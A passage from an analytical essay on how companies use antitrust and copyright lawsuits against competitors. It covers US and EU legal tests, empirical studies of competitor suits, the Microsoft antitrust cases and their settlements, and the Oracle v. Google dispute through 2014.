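In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the requirement to companies that want an injunction instead of money. The beef packer Monfort had asked a court to stop Excel, a competitor owned by Cargill, from buying another packer. Monfort predicted that the merged company would pay more for cattle and charge less for beef, which would cut into Monfort's profits. *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* (Snyder and Kauper, 1991) reports that Monfort also worried that the merged company would start working on Saturdays. The justices saw Monfort's case as a complaint about vigorous competition. A company can still challenge a competitor's merger if it shows a real threat of predatory pricing.

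The requirement is the courts' main answer to the worry that companies use competition law to escape competition. A company cannot sue over a cartel among its competitors, since it can raise its own prices as well. It cannot sue over a merger that only makes a competitor more efficient, or over low prices that still cover costs. It can sue if a competitor has shut it out of the market. Bomse explains in *Prudential Limitations on Private U.S. Antitrust Enforcement* that courts had older rules against plaintiffs whose injuries were too indirect, such as shareholders, but directness is irrelevant when the plaintiff is a competitor.

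None of this applies to a company that complains to a regulator. Chrysler and Ford did not have to show any injury of their own when they asked the FTC to stop the joint venture between General Motors and Toyota.

If a case survives the motion to dismiss, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could side with the plaintiff. Areeda, Baxter and Reasoner (1994), in *Antitrust Policy*, describe how the Supreme Court discouraged summary judgment in antitrust cases in 1962. In 1986, in a case that the television maker Zenith and others had brought against Japanese manufacturers, the Court ruled that evidence which fits lawful competition as well as it fits a conspiracy is not enough by itself. They also warn that judges who grant summary judgment too generously may let real conspirators go free. Summary judgment usually comes after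 some discovery, when the defendant has already paid for much of the work.

### The European test

EU law reaches a similar result through its ban on dominant companies abusing their position. In exceptional circumstances, a lawsuit can be such an abuse. The test comes from a complaint by ITT Promedia, a publisher of telephone directories in Belgium, about lawsuits that the telephone company Belgacom had brought against it. The European Commission rejected that part of the complaint, and an EU court upheld the rejection in 1998.

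Under the Commission's test, a dominant company's lawsuit is an abuse only if it meets two conditions. First, the company could not reasonably have regarded the suit as an attempt to assert its rights, so the suit could serve only to harass the other side. Second, the suit is part of a plan to eliminate competition. The judges read both conditions strictly because they treated access to the courts as a fundamental right. The first condition depends on what the company could reasonably have believed when it sued, even if it later loses.

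In 2012 the same court upheld the Commission's rejection of a complaint by Protégé International, a whiskey company that accused Pernod Ricard of abusively opposing its trademarks. Like the American test, the European one makes motive irrelevant if the claim is reasonable. It also applies only to dominant companies, so it doesn't cover malicious lawsuits by others.

### A malicious lawsuit that survives

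A hypothetical case shows how much a plaintiff can get away with. Alder and Birch both sell payroll software to small businesses, and Birch has 60 percent of the market. Birch gives accountants a large discount if they recommend only Birch to their clients, and about half the country's accountants have signed up. Alder has lost customers as a result and can prove a loss of $4 million.

Alder's lawyers think the company has a 15 percent chance of winning an antitrust suit against Birch. Tripled damages would be $12 million, so the expected award is $1.8 million. The suit would cost $5 million, and Birch has a reputation for never settling. Alder's chief executive still tells the lawyers to file, and writes to a colleague: "We'll probably lose. I want their engineers answering lawyers' questions instead of finishing the new version." The delay would be worth about $6 million to Alder, so the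 suit is worth about $7.8 million before legal costs.

- **Petitioning.** Alder is asking a court for a ruling, so the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects it. It has filed only one suit, so there is no pattern of baseless claims.
- **Sham.** Courts have sometimes found exclusive contracts illegal and sometimes not. A reasonable company could hope to win, so a judge deciding whether the suit is a sham has no reason to consider the chief executive's message.
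- **Plausibility.** The contracts exist, and Alder can quote them in its complaint.
- **Antitrust injury.** Alder lost sales because accountants stopped recommending it, which is the kind of exclusion that competition law is meant to prevent.
- **Summary judgment.** After a year of discovery, Alder's economist testifies that the contracts raised prices and Birch's economist testifies that they lowered them. The judge may well leave that to a jury. Birch's new version is already late.

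Birch would do no better under the European test, because Alder could reasonably think it was asserting its rights, and Alder isn't dominant anyway.

The Chicago court's old approach would have caught Alder, because $1.8 million does not repay $5 million. But it would also have caught an honest small company with a sound claim whose losses were too small to cover its legal fees. Any defendant could also have demanded the plaintiff's private estimates of its chances, which would mean more discovery and another dispute to pay for. There is also a 15 percent chance that Birch's contracts are illegal, in which case the lawsuit would have helped payroll customers even though the chief executive acted out of spite.

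### What the Georgetown cases show

The best evidence on how many real cases resemble Alder's is more than forty years old. In the 1980s, the Georgetown Private Antitrust Litigation Project collected records of private antitrust cases filed between 1973 and 1983 in the federal districts covering San Francisco, Chicago, Manhattan, Atlanta and Kansas City. Shughart's estimates of what a typical lawsuit was worth came from the same project.

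Snyder and Kauper worked with 1,935 of these cases. Where they knew how the two sides were related, competitors had filed about a third of the cases, dealers 28 percent and customers 22 percent. They then read the files of 74 cases in which a company accused competitors of "horizontal" violations, a category mainly meant for price-fixing and dividing up markets.

They picked that category because a company outside a cartel has little reason to sue over it. Yet competitors had filed 24 percent of the suits in this category. Only four of the 74 competitor suits followed a government case, and customers brought most of the suits that did. This complicates the earlier finding that private plaintiffs mostly follow the government, because competitors find most of their cases themselves. That could mean either that they notice violations first or that they sue when there is nothing for the government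 to find.

Half of the 74 suits, 37 in all, turned out to be about exclusion:

- 13 objected to exclusive contracts with buyers.
- 10 claimed that the plaintiff could not get into shops or other outlets.
- 10 alleged predatory pricing.
- 4 claimed that the plaintiff could not get supplies.

Snyder and Kauper checked whether each of these claims could have been true. They argue that exclusion normally harms consumers only in a market that has few sellers and is hard to enter. Most of the cases failed that check. Adding up their verdicts gives about five that passed or came close: one about supplies, two about outlets and two about pricing. They found virtually no merit in the 13 suits over exclusive contracts.

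Some of the weak suits look like plain attempts to stop competition. A wine merchant complained that it could not get access to shops, but its real grievance was that the supermarket chain Safeway had started opening its own liquor stores. Diners' Club sued Air Canada to keep a credit card services contract it was losing.

The stronger suits did not do well in court either. Budget accused the established car rental companies of bribing airport officials to keep it away from the counters inside terminals. Space there is scarce, so the claim made economic sense. Budget lost because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected the other companies' efforts to influence the airports. The doctrine that protects companies from liability for suing can thus also defeat a plausible suit.

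Even the strongest claim about supplies was ambiguous. Two companies sold most of the ready-mixed concrete in New York City. One of them formed a joint venture with a construction contractor, and a competing contractor, Nasso, complained that its concrete then became more expensive. Snyder and Kauper point out that the venture may also have let the first contractor buy concrete at a price closer to what it cost to produce, and so build more. Nasso would have lost business either way, and they doubt that courts can reliably tell whether such a venture raises a rival's costs or lowers its own.

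Competitors' suits ended differently from those of other plaintiffs who alleged the same kind of violation:

| How the case ended | Competitors (67 cases) | Other plaintiffs (183 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed or withdrawn | 37% | 21% |
| Ended by an agreed order before trial | 27% | 40% |
| Settled | 9% | 24% |
| Decided on the merits | 27% | 15% |

Agreed orders probably gave most plaintiffs little or nothing. Defendants won more than 70 percent of the cases that courts decided on the merits, and at least eight of the competitors' 18 decided cases ended in summary judgment for the defendant. The only large settlement made public was the $16.6 million that the camera maker GAF received after accusing Kodak and two flashbulb makers of withholding technical information. The 9 percent settlement rate is far below the 73 percent in Shughart's figures, but those figures cover every kind of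 plaintiff and claim, and may well include outcomes that Snyder and Kauper count as agreed orders.

Six of the 67 suits ended in a settlement, fewer than you'd expect if companies were suing their rivals mainly to extract money. The figures fit better with companies suing to stop a rival from doing something, or to make trouble, and mostly failing to get a court's help. They don't show how much trouble the suits caused defendants while the cases were pending.

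### Did the antitrust injury rule change anything?

The bowling decision came in the middle of the period, so Snyder and Kauper could compare the cases companies filed before and after it. Competitors' share of the horizontal cases fell from 28 to 20 percent, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Their share of all other antitrust cases rose from 34 to 39 percent. Before the decision, 36 percent of competitors' horizontal cases ended in dismissal, and afterwards 39 percent did.

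Snyder and Kauper call their comparison crude because the government was changing its own approach to price-fixing at about the same time. But they expect the rule to stay weak, because a competitor can meet the requirement by describing its grievance as exclusion. Within weeks of Monfort's defeat, the maker of Tastykake snacks persuaded a court that a merger of its competitors threatened it with predatory pricing. The judge's market definition, which covered snack cakes and pies but not brownies, doughnuts and cookies, helped its case.

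They propose barring competitors from bringing antitrust suits and having the federal agencies collect damages for any competitor that a violation has actually harmed.

Page and Blair (1992), in *Controlling the Competitor Plaintiff in Antitrust Litigation*, reply that the comparison was made too early. Few people noticed the bowling decision in 1977. Law reviews commented on it twice, compared with 28 times for the best-known antitrust decision of the same term. The phrase "antitrust injury" appeared in 16 federal trial court opinions in 1978 and 58 in 1987. Judges needed years to work out what the rule meant, so the Georgetown data could not show its full effect.

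Page and Blair also deny that clever wording is enough to get a baseless case through. In Monfort's case the merged company would have had 28.4 percent of the market, too little for predatory pricing to work, and the Supreme Court told judges to check facts like this. In one dispute over a merger of competitors, a trial judge ruled for the defendant, reversed himself after an appeals court was more lenient in another case, and reversed himself again after the Supreme Court tightened the rule in 1990. Page and Blair take this as evidence that the lower courts were coming to follow the Supreme Court.

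Page and Blair also point to summary judgment. In one survey of published rulings in conspiracy cases after 1986, judges had granted it 64 times and denied it 13 times, though Page and Blair admit that judges are more likely to write an opinion when they grant it. Private antitrust filings fell from 1,457 in 1980 to 521 in 1990. Courts can also rule quickly. In September 1990, one company sued to stop a merger, and by the end of February 1991 the judge had held hearings and ruled against the company.

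Page and Blair add that courts had ended most of the competitors' suits in the Georgetown sample early, on the pleadings or by summary judgment. This is a slight overstatement, because dismissals and summary judgments together account for about half of the 67 suits, and plaintiffs withdrew some of the dismissed suits themselves. But their main objection to banning competitors' suits is convincing. If the theories about exclusion cannot separate good conduct from bad, government lawyers will have the same difficulty with them as private plaintiffs do, and a ban would not solve it.

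The fall in filings is harder to interpret than Page and Blair suggest. Flynn (1990), in *Which past is prolog?*, argued that judges hostile to private plaintiffs were putting up technical barriers in the same decade that might end private enforcement altogether. Those barriers would have reduced filings whether they kept out bad cases or good ones. Government enforcement was also shrinking, so private plaintiffs had fewer government victories to follow with suits of their own.

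The Georgetown sample has other limits. Snyder and Kauper studied 74 suits, only about 4 percent of all the cases, in a category where a competitor's claim is unlikely to be sound. They doubt that the other cases were much better, but they did not read them. They judged merit from complaints, court papers and researchers' notes, so a sound case with few documents would have looked weak. Suits that settle privately also leave little evidence of who was right. The data predate the decisions of 1986, 1993 and 2007, so they are poor evidence of how often a weak case would survive now, and no evidence about companies that run app stores or AI models.

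### What investors think a lawsuit is worth

Researchers can use share prices to study suits that end in secret settlements, because investors react when a company sues and not only when the case ends. In a 1995 article on private antitrust suits between companies, the economists John Bizjak and Jeffrey Coles found that, on average, the defendant's shares fell and the plaintiff's rose when the plaintiff sued.

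The rise in the plaintiff's share price is roughly what investors think the suit is worth, including the benefit of a distracted competitor, minus its costs. The study therefore supports the idea that suing a rival can be profitable, but it does not show whether the profit arises because the rival broke the law. The defendant's shares would fall whether investors expected it to lose a sound case or to spend years and a lot of money defeating a bad one.

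## What did Microsoft's rivals achieve by going to the antitrust authorities?

The cases against Microsoft show more about what rivals can gain from complaining than share prices or old court files do. Competitors asked the authorities in Washington and Brussels to act, American and European judges ruled on the evidence, and Microsoft paid five competitors about $4 billion to settle.

### Netscape's complaint

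In the mid-1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on most of the world's personal computers, and Netscape's Navigator was the most popular web browser. A browser could make the choice of operating system matter less. Page and Childers (2012), in *Antitrust, Innovation, and Product Design in Platform Markets*, explain that programmers who write for Windows use its application programming interfaces (APIs), ready-made functions for things like opening files and displaying dialog boxes. Users chose Windows because so many programs ran on it, and programmers wrote for it because it had so many users. A new operating system would start without users or programs. Navigator also had APIs, and it ran on many operating systems. If programmers wrote for the browser, people could leave Windows without losing their programs. Java, a programming platform from the computer maker Sun Microsystems, created the same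 risk for Microsoft.

In August 1996 Gary Reback, a lawyer for Netscape, wrote to Joel Klein, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department. digi.no's *Brevet fra Netscape* (1996) reproduces the letter. Reback accused Microsoft of charging computer makers about $3 more per copy of Windows if they displayed a competing browser as prominently as Microsoft's own, Internet Explorer. He calculated that at 40 million copies a year, displaying them equally would cost computer makers more than $100 million. He also wrote that Microsoft gave internet providers a place on the Windows screen if they made other browsers harder to get, and had offered some telecom customers $5 for every copy of Netscape Navigator they replaced.

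Netscape had learned of these offers by word of mouth, because Microsoft made the recipients promise to keep them secret. Netscape could not demand the documents without suing. Reback therefore asked the Justice Department to send civil investigative demands, its compulsory requests for evidence, to computer makers, internet providers and large customers, and he offered to help choose which ones. He also suggested handing the matter to the FTC if Klein's division was short of staff. That year Reback and his colleague Susan Creighton also made the argument in a paper of more than 200 pages.

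Five years later a federal appeals court ruled on much of the same conduct, so most of Netscape's accusations can be compared with a verdict:

| Netscape's accusation in 1996 | The appeals court's ruling in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft pressed computer makers to hide rival browsers | Illegal, for most of the license terms that stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer or promoting a rival |
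| Microsoft traded space on the Windows screen for internet providers' loyalty | Illegal |
| Microsoft bundled its browser with Windows to shut out others | Partly illegal: Microsoft had no good reason to mix the two programs' code or to make the browser hard to remove |
| Microsoft gave its browser away to ruin competitors | Not illegal |
| Microsoft hid APIs from makers of internet server software and limited how they could use Windows | Not part of the case |

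Netscape was right about the practices that did most to keep Navigator away from users. Its complaint about Microsoft's free browser was about a low price, and the judges treated it that way.

Reback had argued that Microsoft was breaking a 1994 settlement in which it agreed to stop charging computer makers a Windows fee for every machine they shipped, with or without Windows. In October 1997 the Justice Department adopted his argument and asked a court to enforce the settlement. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, agreed, but an appeals court overturned him, as Hylton (2015) recounts in *Microsoft after Fifteen Years*. On May 18, 1998, shortly before that defeat, the department had filed a much broader antitrust suit. Twenty states and the District of Columbia filed a similar one the same day, according to Internet News' *Complete Text Of DOJ/Microsoft Antitrust Suit* (1998).

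### The American trial

Wired reported in 2000 that Klein's staff went to Silicon Valley to look for witnesses and tips, and that companies occasionally gave them confidential papers. Executives from Netscape, Sun, AOL, Apple and IBM testified. A Justice Department trial filing cites Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale, on how quickly Navigator had caught on. It also cites testimony by James Gosling, who led the creation of Java, on why Sun wanted programs that would run on any operating system.

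Sun was already suing Microsoft. It had licensed Java to Microsoft in 1996 for about $3.75 million a year, and in October 1997 it sued for $35 million, alleging that Microsoft had altered Java so that some programs would run only on Windows, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2004). The dispute became a featured part of the government's case, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sun Suit Sheds Light on Microsoft’s Tactics*. The appeals court later ruled that Microsoft was free to write a faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's, but that it broke the law by misleading programmers into thinking that programs they wrote with its tools would run on other systems.

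Rivals were vulnerable as witnesses because Microsoft could point to their own reasons for testifying. Tech Monitor reported that Microsoft's lawyers showed the court a Sun presentation about Kona, a planned Java-based operating system for desktop computers, and Jive, which was supposed to compete with the business version of Windows. The slides made Sun look like an ambitious competitor, but they also supported the government's claim that Java could threaten Windows.

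Microsoft's own files probably hurt it more than what its rivals told the authorities. The Justice Department quoted a 1996 presentation in which a Microsoft executive called Netscape and Sun "smart, aggressive" companies with "a big lead." In his findings of fact, Judge Jackson (1999) described how Microsoft's executives realized they could win a large share of internet users at once if AOL, the biggest internet provider, distributed Internet Explorer instead of Navigator. AOL agreed in exchange for a place on the Windows desktop.

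On June 7, 2000, Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A former Microsoft executive recalls in Hardcore Software's *062. Split Up Microsoft* that much of the press treated the case as over. A year later the appeals court unanimously upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. But it threw out the break-up, reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and removed Jackson from the case for giving interviews to reporters while it was pending. It also sent the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied the browser to Windows back to the lower court, and the government dropped it.

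Hylton argues that the court contradicted itself when it condemned Microsoft for protecting its monopoly by building the browser into Windows, but allowed that the same design might have benefits that would justify it under tying law. His criticism does not apply to Microsoft's contracts with computer makers and internet providers, which are the clearest violations in the case.

The judges thought it was enough that Microsoft had used illegal means against young technologies that might have become competitors. They did not require proof that Navigator or Java would have displaced Windows if Microsoft had left them alone, which nobody could know.

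In November 2001 the Justice Department settled the case without breaking up Microsoft. Microsoft kept its browser in Windows, but it had to let computer makers promote competing programs and could not retaliate against those that did. It also had to publish the APIs that its own browser and similar programs used, and license the protocols that let other companies' servers communicate with Windows computers.

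Rivals had much less influence over this remedy than over the decision to sue. Klein visited Silicon Valley in October 1999, shortly before Jackson's findings, yet Wired found hardly any prominent technology executive willing to discuss remedies in public. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association, appealed against the settlement, according to Microsoft's *Legal Newsroom Archive*. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee (2005), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, report that the appeals court unanimously rejected the challenges in June 2004. (Schmalensee had been Microsoft's economist at the trial.)

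### Oracle's investigators

Oracle, whose databases competed with Microsoft's, tried to influence public opinion instead. On June 27, 2000, Oracle (2000) admitted that it had hired a detective agency, Investigative Group International, to investigate the Independent Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. Oracle said Microsoft had funded the two groups' work to influence the public during the trial. Liedtke (2000) of the Associated Press wrote that the agency had also allegedly offered janitors $1,200 for a look at the trash of a third group, the Association for Competitive Technology. Oracle did not take responsibility for the alleged offer.

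Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, defended the project as a "civic duty," according to Linux Today's *sj mercury ellison defends snooping on microsoft as public service*. CNNfn's *Oracle CEO rips into Gates* (2000) recorded that he also claimed not to have heard of the agency until that week, which reporters found very hard to believe. The Independent Institute (2000) denied being a front group and accused Oracle of a smear campaign, but Microsoft had paid for newspaper advertisements in which the institute presented academics who opposed the case. Oracle, Sun and Netscape had funded a lobbying group called ProComp that campaigned for the case.

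Oracle probably did not affect the verdict. It hired the agency as the trial testimony was ending, about a year before the story broke, and newspaper advertisements were not evidence in the case. Readers did learn who was paying for some of the arguments they had read. But Oracle hid its own part in the dispute for a year while complaining that Microsoft hid its funding.

### The European cases

Sun also had a dispute with Microsoft over servers, the machines that store files and manage passwords for an office network. In 1998 Sun asked Microsoft for the technical information it needed to make its servers work as smoothly with Windows computers as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft refused, and that December Sun complained to the European Commission. The Commission later widened its investigation to Windows Media Player, which Microsoft had built into Windows and which competed with a player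 from RealNetworks.

In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding interoperability information and by bundling the media player. It fined Microsoft €497 million, ordered it to give competing server makers that information, and required it to offer a version of Windows without the player. An EU court upheld both findings in 2007. Hylton traces the Commission's media player decision to the American appeals court's reasoning about the browser.

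The media player order failed. Microsoft could charge the same price for the version of Windows without the player, so computer makers had no reason to order it, and by the spring of 2006 they had bought fewer than 2,000 copies. The interoperability order eventually worked. Microsoft argued for years over the documentation and what it could charge for it, and the Commission fined it another €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008. A court later reduced the 2008 fine to €860 million. In December 2007 the developers of Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows computers, obtained the documentation for a single payment of €10,000.

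That same month the Norwegian browser maker Opera complained to the Commission that Microsoft was still bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show European users a screen for choosing a browser. It then left the screen out of an update for more than a year, affecting about 15 million computers, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. Opera remained a small browser. Internet Explorer had been losing users to Firefox since 2004, before the choice screen existed, and most of them ended up with Google's Chrome.

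### What Microsoft paid its rivals

Neither authority could award the complainants money, so they had to seek it from Microsoft themselves. Webster (2000) reported in *PC Week* that Sun had been considering a lawsuit since Jackson's ruling of April 2000. AOL, Sun and the operating-system maker Be all sued between January and March 2002, within about four months of the government's settlement. They could build on violations that the appeals court had already confirmed. Galli (2002) reported in *Sun Sues Microsoft Over Java* that Sun wanted damages for the harm to Java and for Microsoft's illegal efforts to keep its monopoly.

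| Company | Settled | Amount | Announced effect on the European case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Time Warner, owner of Netscape | May 2003 | $750 million | None |
| Be | September 2003 | $23.25 million | None |
| Sun | April 2004 | $1.95 billion | Sun declared its aims there satisfied |
| Novell | November 2004 | $536 million | Novell agreed to withdraw |
| RealNetworks | October 2005 | $761 million in cash and services | RealNetworks agreed to withdraw |

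The antitrust claims were worth less than these settlement totals. The Register puts the antitrust part of Sun's settlement at $700 million, less than the $1 billion Sun had sued for. The remaining $1.25 billion covered patents and royalties, including a $900 million patent payment that LinuxInsider's *Sharks, Laziness and Sun’s Gateway to Success* wrongly describes as penalties for past behavior. About $300 million of RealNetworks' total was for promoting its music and games.

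The settlements with AOL and Be came too late to save Netscape's browser or Be's operating system. AOL had itself helped to push Navigator aside by favoring Internet Explorer, then acquired Netscape's right to sue when it bought the company in 1999. Its settlement included a free seven-year license to use Internet Explorer, and within weeks AOL shut down what was left of Netscape's browser team. Before Be settled, it had sold its technology to the handheld computer maker Palm for $11 million, less than half of what Microsoft later paid it.

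Sun gained little else from litigation. In December 2002 a judge ordered Microsoft to include Sun's version of Java with Windows while the case was pending, but an appeals court reversed the order six months later. Novell excluded a claim over WordPerfect, its former word processor, from its settlement. It sued on that claim within days and lost after ten years of litigation.

Novell and RealNetworks had to leave the European case, while AOL and Be announced no promise to do so. Sun's change of sides was the most striking. The Register noted that in closed hearings in late 2003 Sun's lawyers had called Microsoft's program for licensing its protocols ineffective. A few months later Sun became the program's biggest customer, which made the program look more credible. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also settled in November 2004, reportedly for almost $20 million. It withdrew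 from the European case and gave up trying to take the American settlement to the Supreme Court.

Paying off the complainants did not protect Microsoft in Brussels, because they did not control the case. The Commission had already issued its decision before any of these four opponents settled, and it had most of its evidence on file. If Microsoft had settled with them in 2000, the Commission might have struggled to find engineers willing to explain what the missing information was for. Samba's developers stayed in the case to the end and got the documentation that Sun had asked for nine years earlier.

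### Was the rest of the industry better off?

Bittlingmayer and Hazlett (2000), in *DOS Kapital*, used stock prices to gauge what investors thought of the government's early actions against Microsoft. They tracked the combined value of 159 other computer companies around news of federal antitrust enforcement against Microsoft from 1991 through 1997. That value fell by an average of more than $1 billion around 29 reports of enforcement, and rose around eight reports that the government had retreated or suffered a setback.

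The 159 companies included Microsoft's competitors and firms whose products worked with Windows. If Microsoft was harming competition and the government could stop it, both groups should have gained. In UC Davis' *Microsoft suit will hurt industry, study finds*, Hazlett gives the examples of Intel and the computer maker Compaq, which would benefit from a more efficient software industry. Investors apparently expected the companies to lose instead.

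Bittlingmayer and Hazlett present the result as evidence against the joint claim that Microsoft's conduct was anticompetitive and that enforcement made the industry more efficient. The appeals court later confirmed that Microsoft's conduct in the browser case was anticompetitive, so the study now mainly raises doubts about whether enforcement made the industry more efficient.

Its main weakness is that share prices reflect the expected profits of listed companies, and leave out customers' gains and companies that don't exist yet. A computer maker that depends on Windows may lose from an investigation that helps everyone else. The average loss was also small. Intel alone was worth more than $100 billion by the end of 1997, so the index could easily move by more than $1 billion on a quiet day, and the result depends on the pattern across all 37 reports. The data also stop before the 1998 lawsuit,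 so they don't cover investors' reaction to the case Netscape had asked for.

*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) follows American makers of infrastructure software, the programs that run a company's databases, networks and security, from 1998 to 2004 to study what happened after the 2001 settlement. The sample started with 78 listed companies, and 66 remained after matching similar ones. Microsoft had 16 percent of the market for databases and 15 percent of the market for developer tools, but less than 2 percent each of the markets for application integration, network management and security. If the settlement restrained Microsoft, companies in the first two markets should have noticed it most.

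They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (after − before, where Microsoft was strong) − (after − before, where Microsoft was weak)

An event that affects all software companies equally, such as the end of the dot-com boom, cancels out. The full model also adjusts for each company's size, research spending, acquisitions and years on the stock market.

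Companies in markets where Microsoft was strong gained an average of 4.2 patents a year relative to the comparison group, an increase of about 70 percent (a coefficient of 0.53). The increase came from companies with less than a tenth of their market, while patenting by larger companies did not change. Return on sales, which is profit as a share of revenue, fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The profit gap faded over ten years, but the increase in patents lasted.

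The companies seemed to notice a change in Microsoft. In the strong markets, the share that named it as a competitor in their annual reports fell from 91 to 66 percent, compared with a fall from 66 to 60 percent elsewhere. But the companies did not turn the additional patents into more products, and the number of private firms fell more in the strong markets (30 percent) than in the others (20 percent). Thatchenkery and Katila think that smaller companies had relied on Microsoft more than they realized. One of their examples is Microsoft's version of Java, which reviewers had praised for its speed and which Microsoft phased out after the investigation.

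The main weakness of this study is that it compares only five markets, and Microsoft was strong in only two. Anything else that happened to databases and developer tools after 2001 would look like an effect of the settlement. Microsoft's 2002 launch of .NET, a major new set of developer tools, may have had such an effect. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2001, which makes other explanations less likely but does not rule them out. The profit figure is also unreliable. The regression coefficient is −0.58, which taken literally means a fall of 58 percentage points instead of 9, and returns varied enormously from company to company. The study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

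If the results are right, Microsoft's competitors invented more but earned less for several years. A company that complains about a rival hopes for a better result than this, though customers may have welcomed it.

### Did the case make room for Google?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998, four months after the Justice Department sued Microsoft. Reback has argued that Google exists because of antitrust enforcement. In the early 2000s more than 90 percent of web users had Internet Explorer, so nearly all of Google's users reached it through a Microsoft product. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine, or pressed computer makers to leave Google off their machines, as it had done with Navigator.

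The settlement made this riskier. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for promoting a competitor's software, and in 2006 Google made a deal with Dell to install its programs on new computers. In 2007 Google complained that the search built into Windows Vista interfered with Google's program for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed to make changes. Thatchenkery and Katila also cite a business-school case study that found the lawsuit had made Microsoft's leaders "skittish about bundling."

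Bill Gates agrees that the case hurt Microsoft, and has blamed the distraction for Windows losing the phone market to Google's Android. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that Microsoft's phones weren't good enough. But if he is right, Google benefited from the burden of the litigation (B in the rule for when a lawsuit is worth filing), and a baseless case could have helped it in the same way.

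Most of the evidence on the other side is about search. Google had the better product, and Yahoo chose it to power its searches in 2000, before the settlement. Microsoft bought its search results from other companies and did not launch its own engine until 2005, when Google was well ahead. The settlement had no rules about search engines. It did not weaken Microsoft's position in browsers either, since Internet Explorer's share was still growing in 2002. Thatchenkery and Katila found no wave of new companies in the markets they studied.

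Google therefore probably did not need the case to get started. The case could have mattered more from about 2004, when Microsoft had decided to compete in search and still controlled the browser most people used. Nobody can show that Microsoft would have blocked Google without the case, but it had done much the same to Netscape, and by then its lawyers knew that the courts considered that illegal. By 2011 Microsoft was complaining to the European Commission about Google.

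## What did Oracle v. Google change for software companies?

In January 2010 Oracle completed its $7.4 billion purchase of Sun Microsystems and became the owner of Java. That August it sued Google, claiming that the Android phone system infringed seven Java patents and the copyright in Java. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Oracle asked for damages, an order against further copying and the destruction of every infringing copy. The copyright claim lasted until April 2021. The central question was whether a company may copy the names that programmers use to access a competitor's software.

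### What Google copied

Besides its ready-made functions, an application programming interface (API) includes the names and rules that programmers use to run them. One function in Java finds the larger of two whole numbers. Its code could look like this:

```
public static int max(int x, int y) {
    if (x > y) return x;
    else return y;
}
```

The first line is the declaration, or declaring code. It names the function and specifies that it takes two whole numbers and returns one. The lines below it are the implementing code, which carries out the task. As Oyez's *Google LLC v. Oracle America Inc* explains, a programmer who wants the larger of 2 and 3 types `java.lang.Math.max(2, 3)`, and the computer runs the implementing code. The longer name shows that `max` is in a class called `Math`, which is in a package called `java.lang`. The Federal Circuit's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc*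 (2014) repeats a trial judge's comparison of Java to a library, in which packages are shelves, classes are books and functions are how-to chapters.

Another company can keep the first line and write the rest differently:

```
public static int max(int x, int y) {
    return (x > y) ? x : y;
}
```

Programmers can use this version without learning anything new. Google did the same with 37 of Java's 166 packages. It copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, which named some 6,000 functions, and wrote nearly all of the implementing code itself. Android had about 15 million lines in total, and it took 100 programmers more than three years to build, according to Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*. (Ochoa, a law professor, signed a brief supporting Google.)

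Google had asked Sun for a license in 2005. Sun wanted $30 million to $50 million, and Google's chief executive later said Google would have paid that, but the companies disagreed about control. Sun insisted that a program written for one Java system should run on all of them, and Google would not make Android compatible. After the talks failed, Google decided to "do Java anyway," even if that meant "perhaps making enemies along the way." The jury heard this evidence, according to a 2018 ruling in the appendix that Google (2019) filed with the Supreme Court.

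Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, publicly congratulated Google on Android in 2007 and later testified that he didn't think Google had needed permission. Oracle could still sue after it bought Sun. Ochoa explains that copyright law's three-year time limit restarts with each new infringement, and that a defendant cannot object within that period that the owner waited too long. A company can therefore buy a copyright and sue over copying that the previous owner welcomed.

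### What Oracle stood to gain

A copyright owner can claim both its own losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. Before a second trial in 2016, Oracle asked for about $9.3 billion. Only $475 million of this was for Oracle's losses, and the other $8.8 billion was a share of Google's profits (Vanian, *Oracle Wants Google To Cough Up $9.3 Billion*, 2016). Oracle's expert reached the $8.8 billion by reasoning that Android had brought Google about $40 billion in revenue, that $11.4 billion of this was profit, and that Oracle deserved more than three quarters of the profit (Fortune, *Google to Face Off Against Oracle Next Week in $8.8 Billion Lawsuit*, 2016).

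Oracle claimed almost twenty times the loss, compared with three times in an antitrust suit. The claim was also more than Oracle had paid for Sun. Even a 5 percent chance of winning it would have been worth about $460 million, so the suit could be worthwhile for Oracle whether or not it cared about distracting Google.

Oracle also had a real commercial grievance, because it charged manufacturers for using Java in their devices and Android was free. The jury heard that Amazon had paid for Java in its Kindle, switched to Android for the Kindle Fire, and then got a steep discount on Java for the next Kindle by threatening to use Android instead.

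### Eleven years in court

In 2012 a jury rejected the patent claims and found that Google had infringed the copyright, but could not agree on whether the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The judge, William Alsup, then ruled that copyright did not protect the declarations, because there is only one way to write the declaration of a given function and copyright does not cover a system or method of operation.

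The Federal Circuit, the national appeals court for patent cases, reversed this in 2014 because it considered Sun's naming and arrangement of the functions creative enough to protect. The appeal went there instead of to the regional court in San Francisco only because Oracle's original complaint included patent claims, although neither side appealed the patent verdict. A company can influence which judges hear its copyright appeal by adding a patent claim, even if that claim fails.

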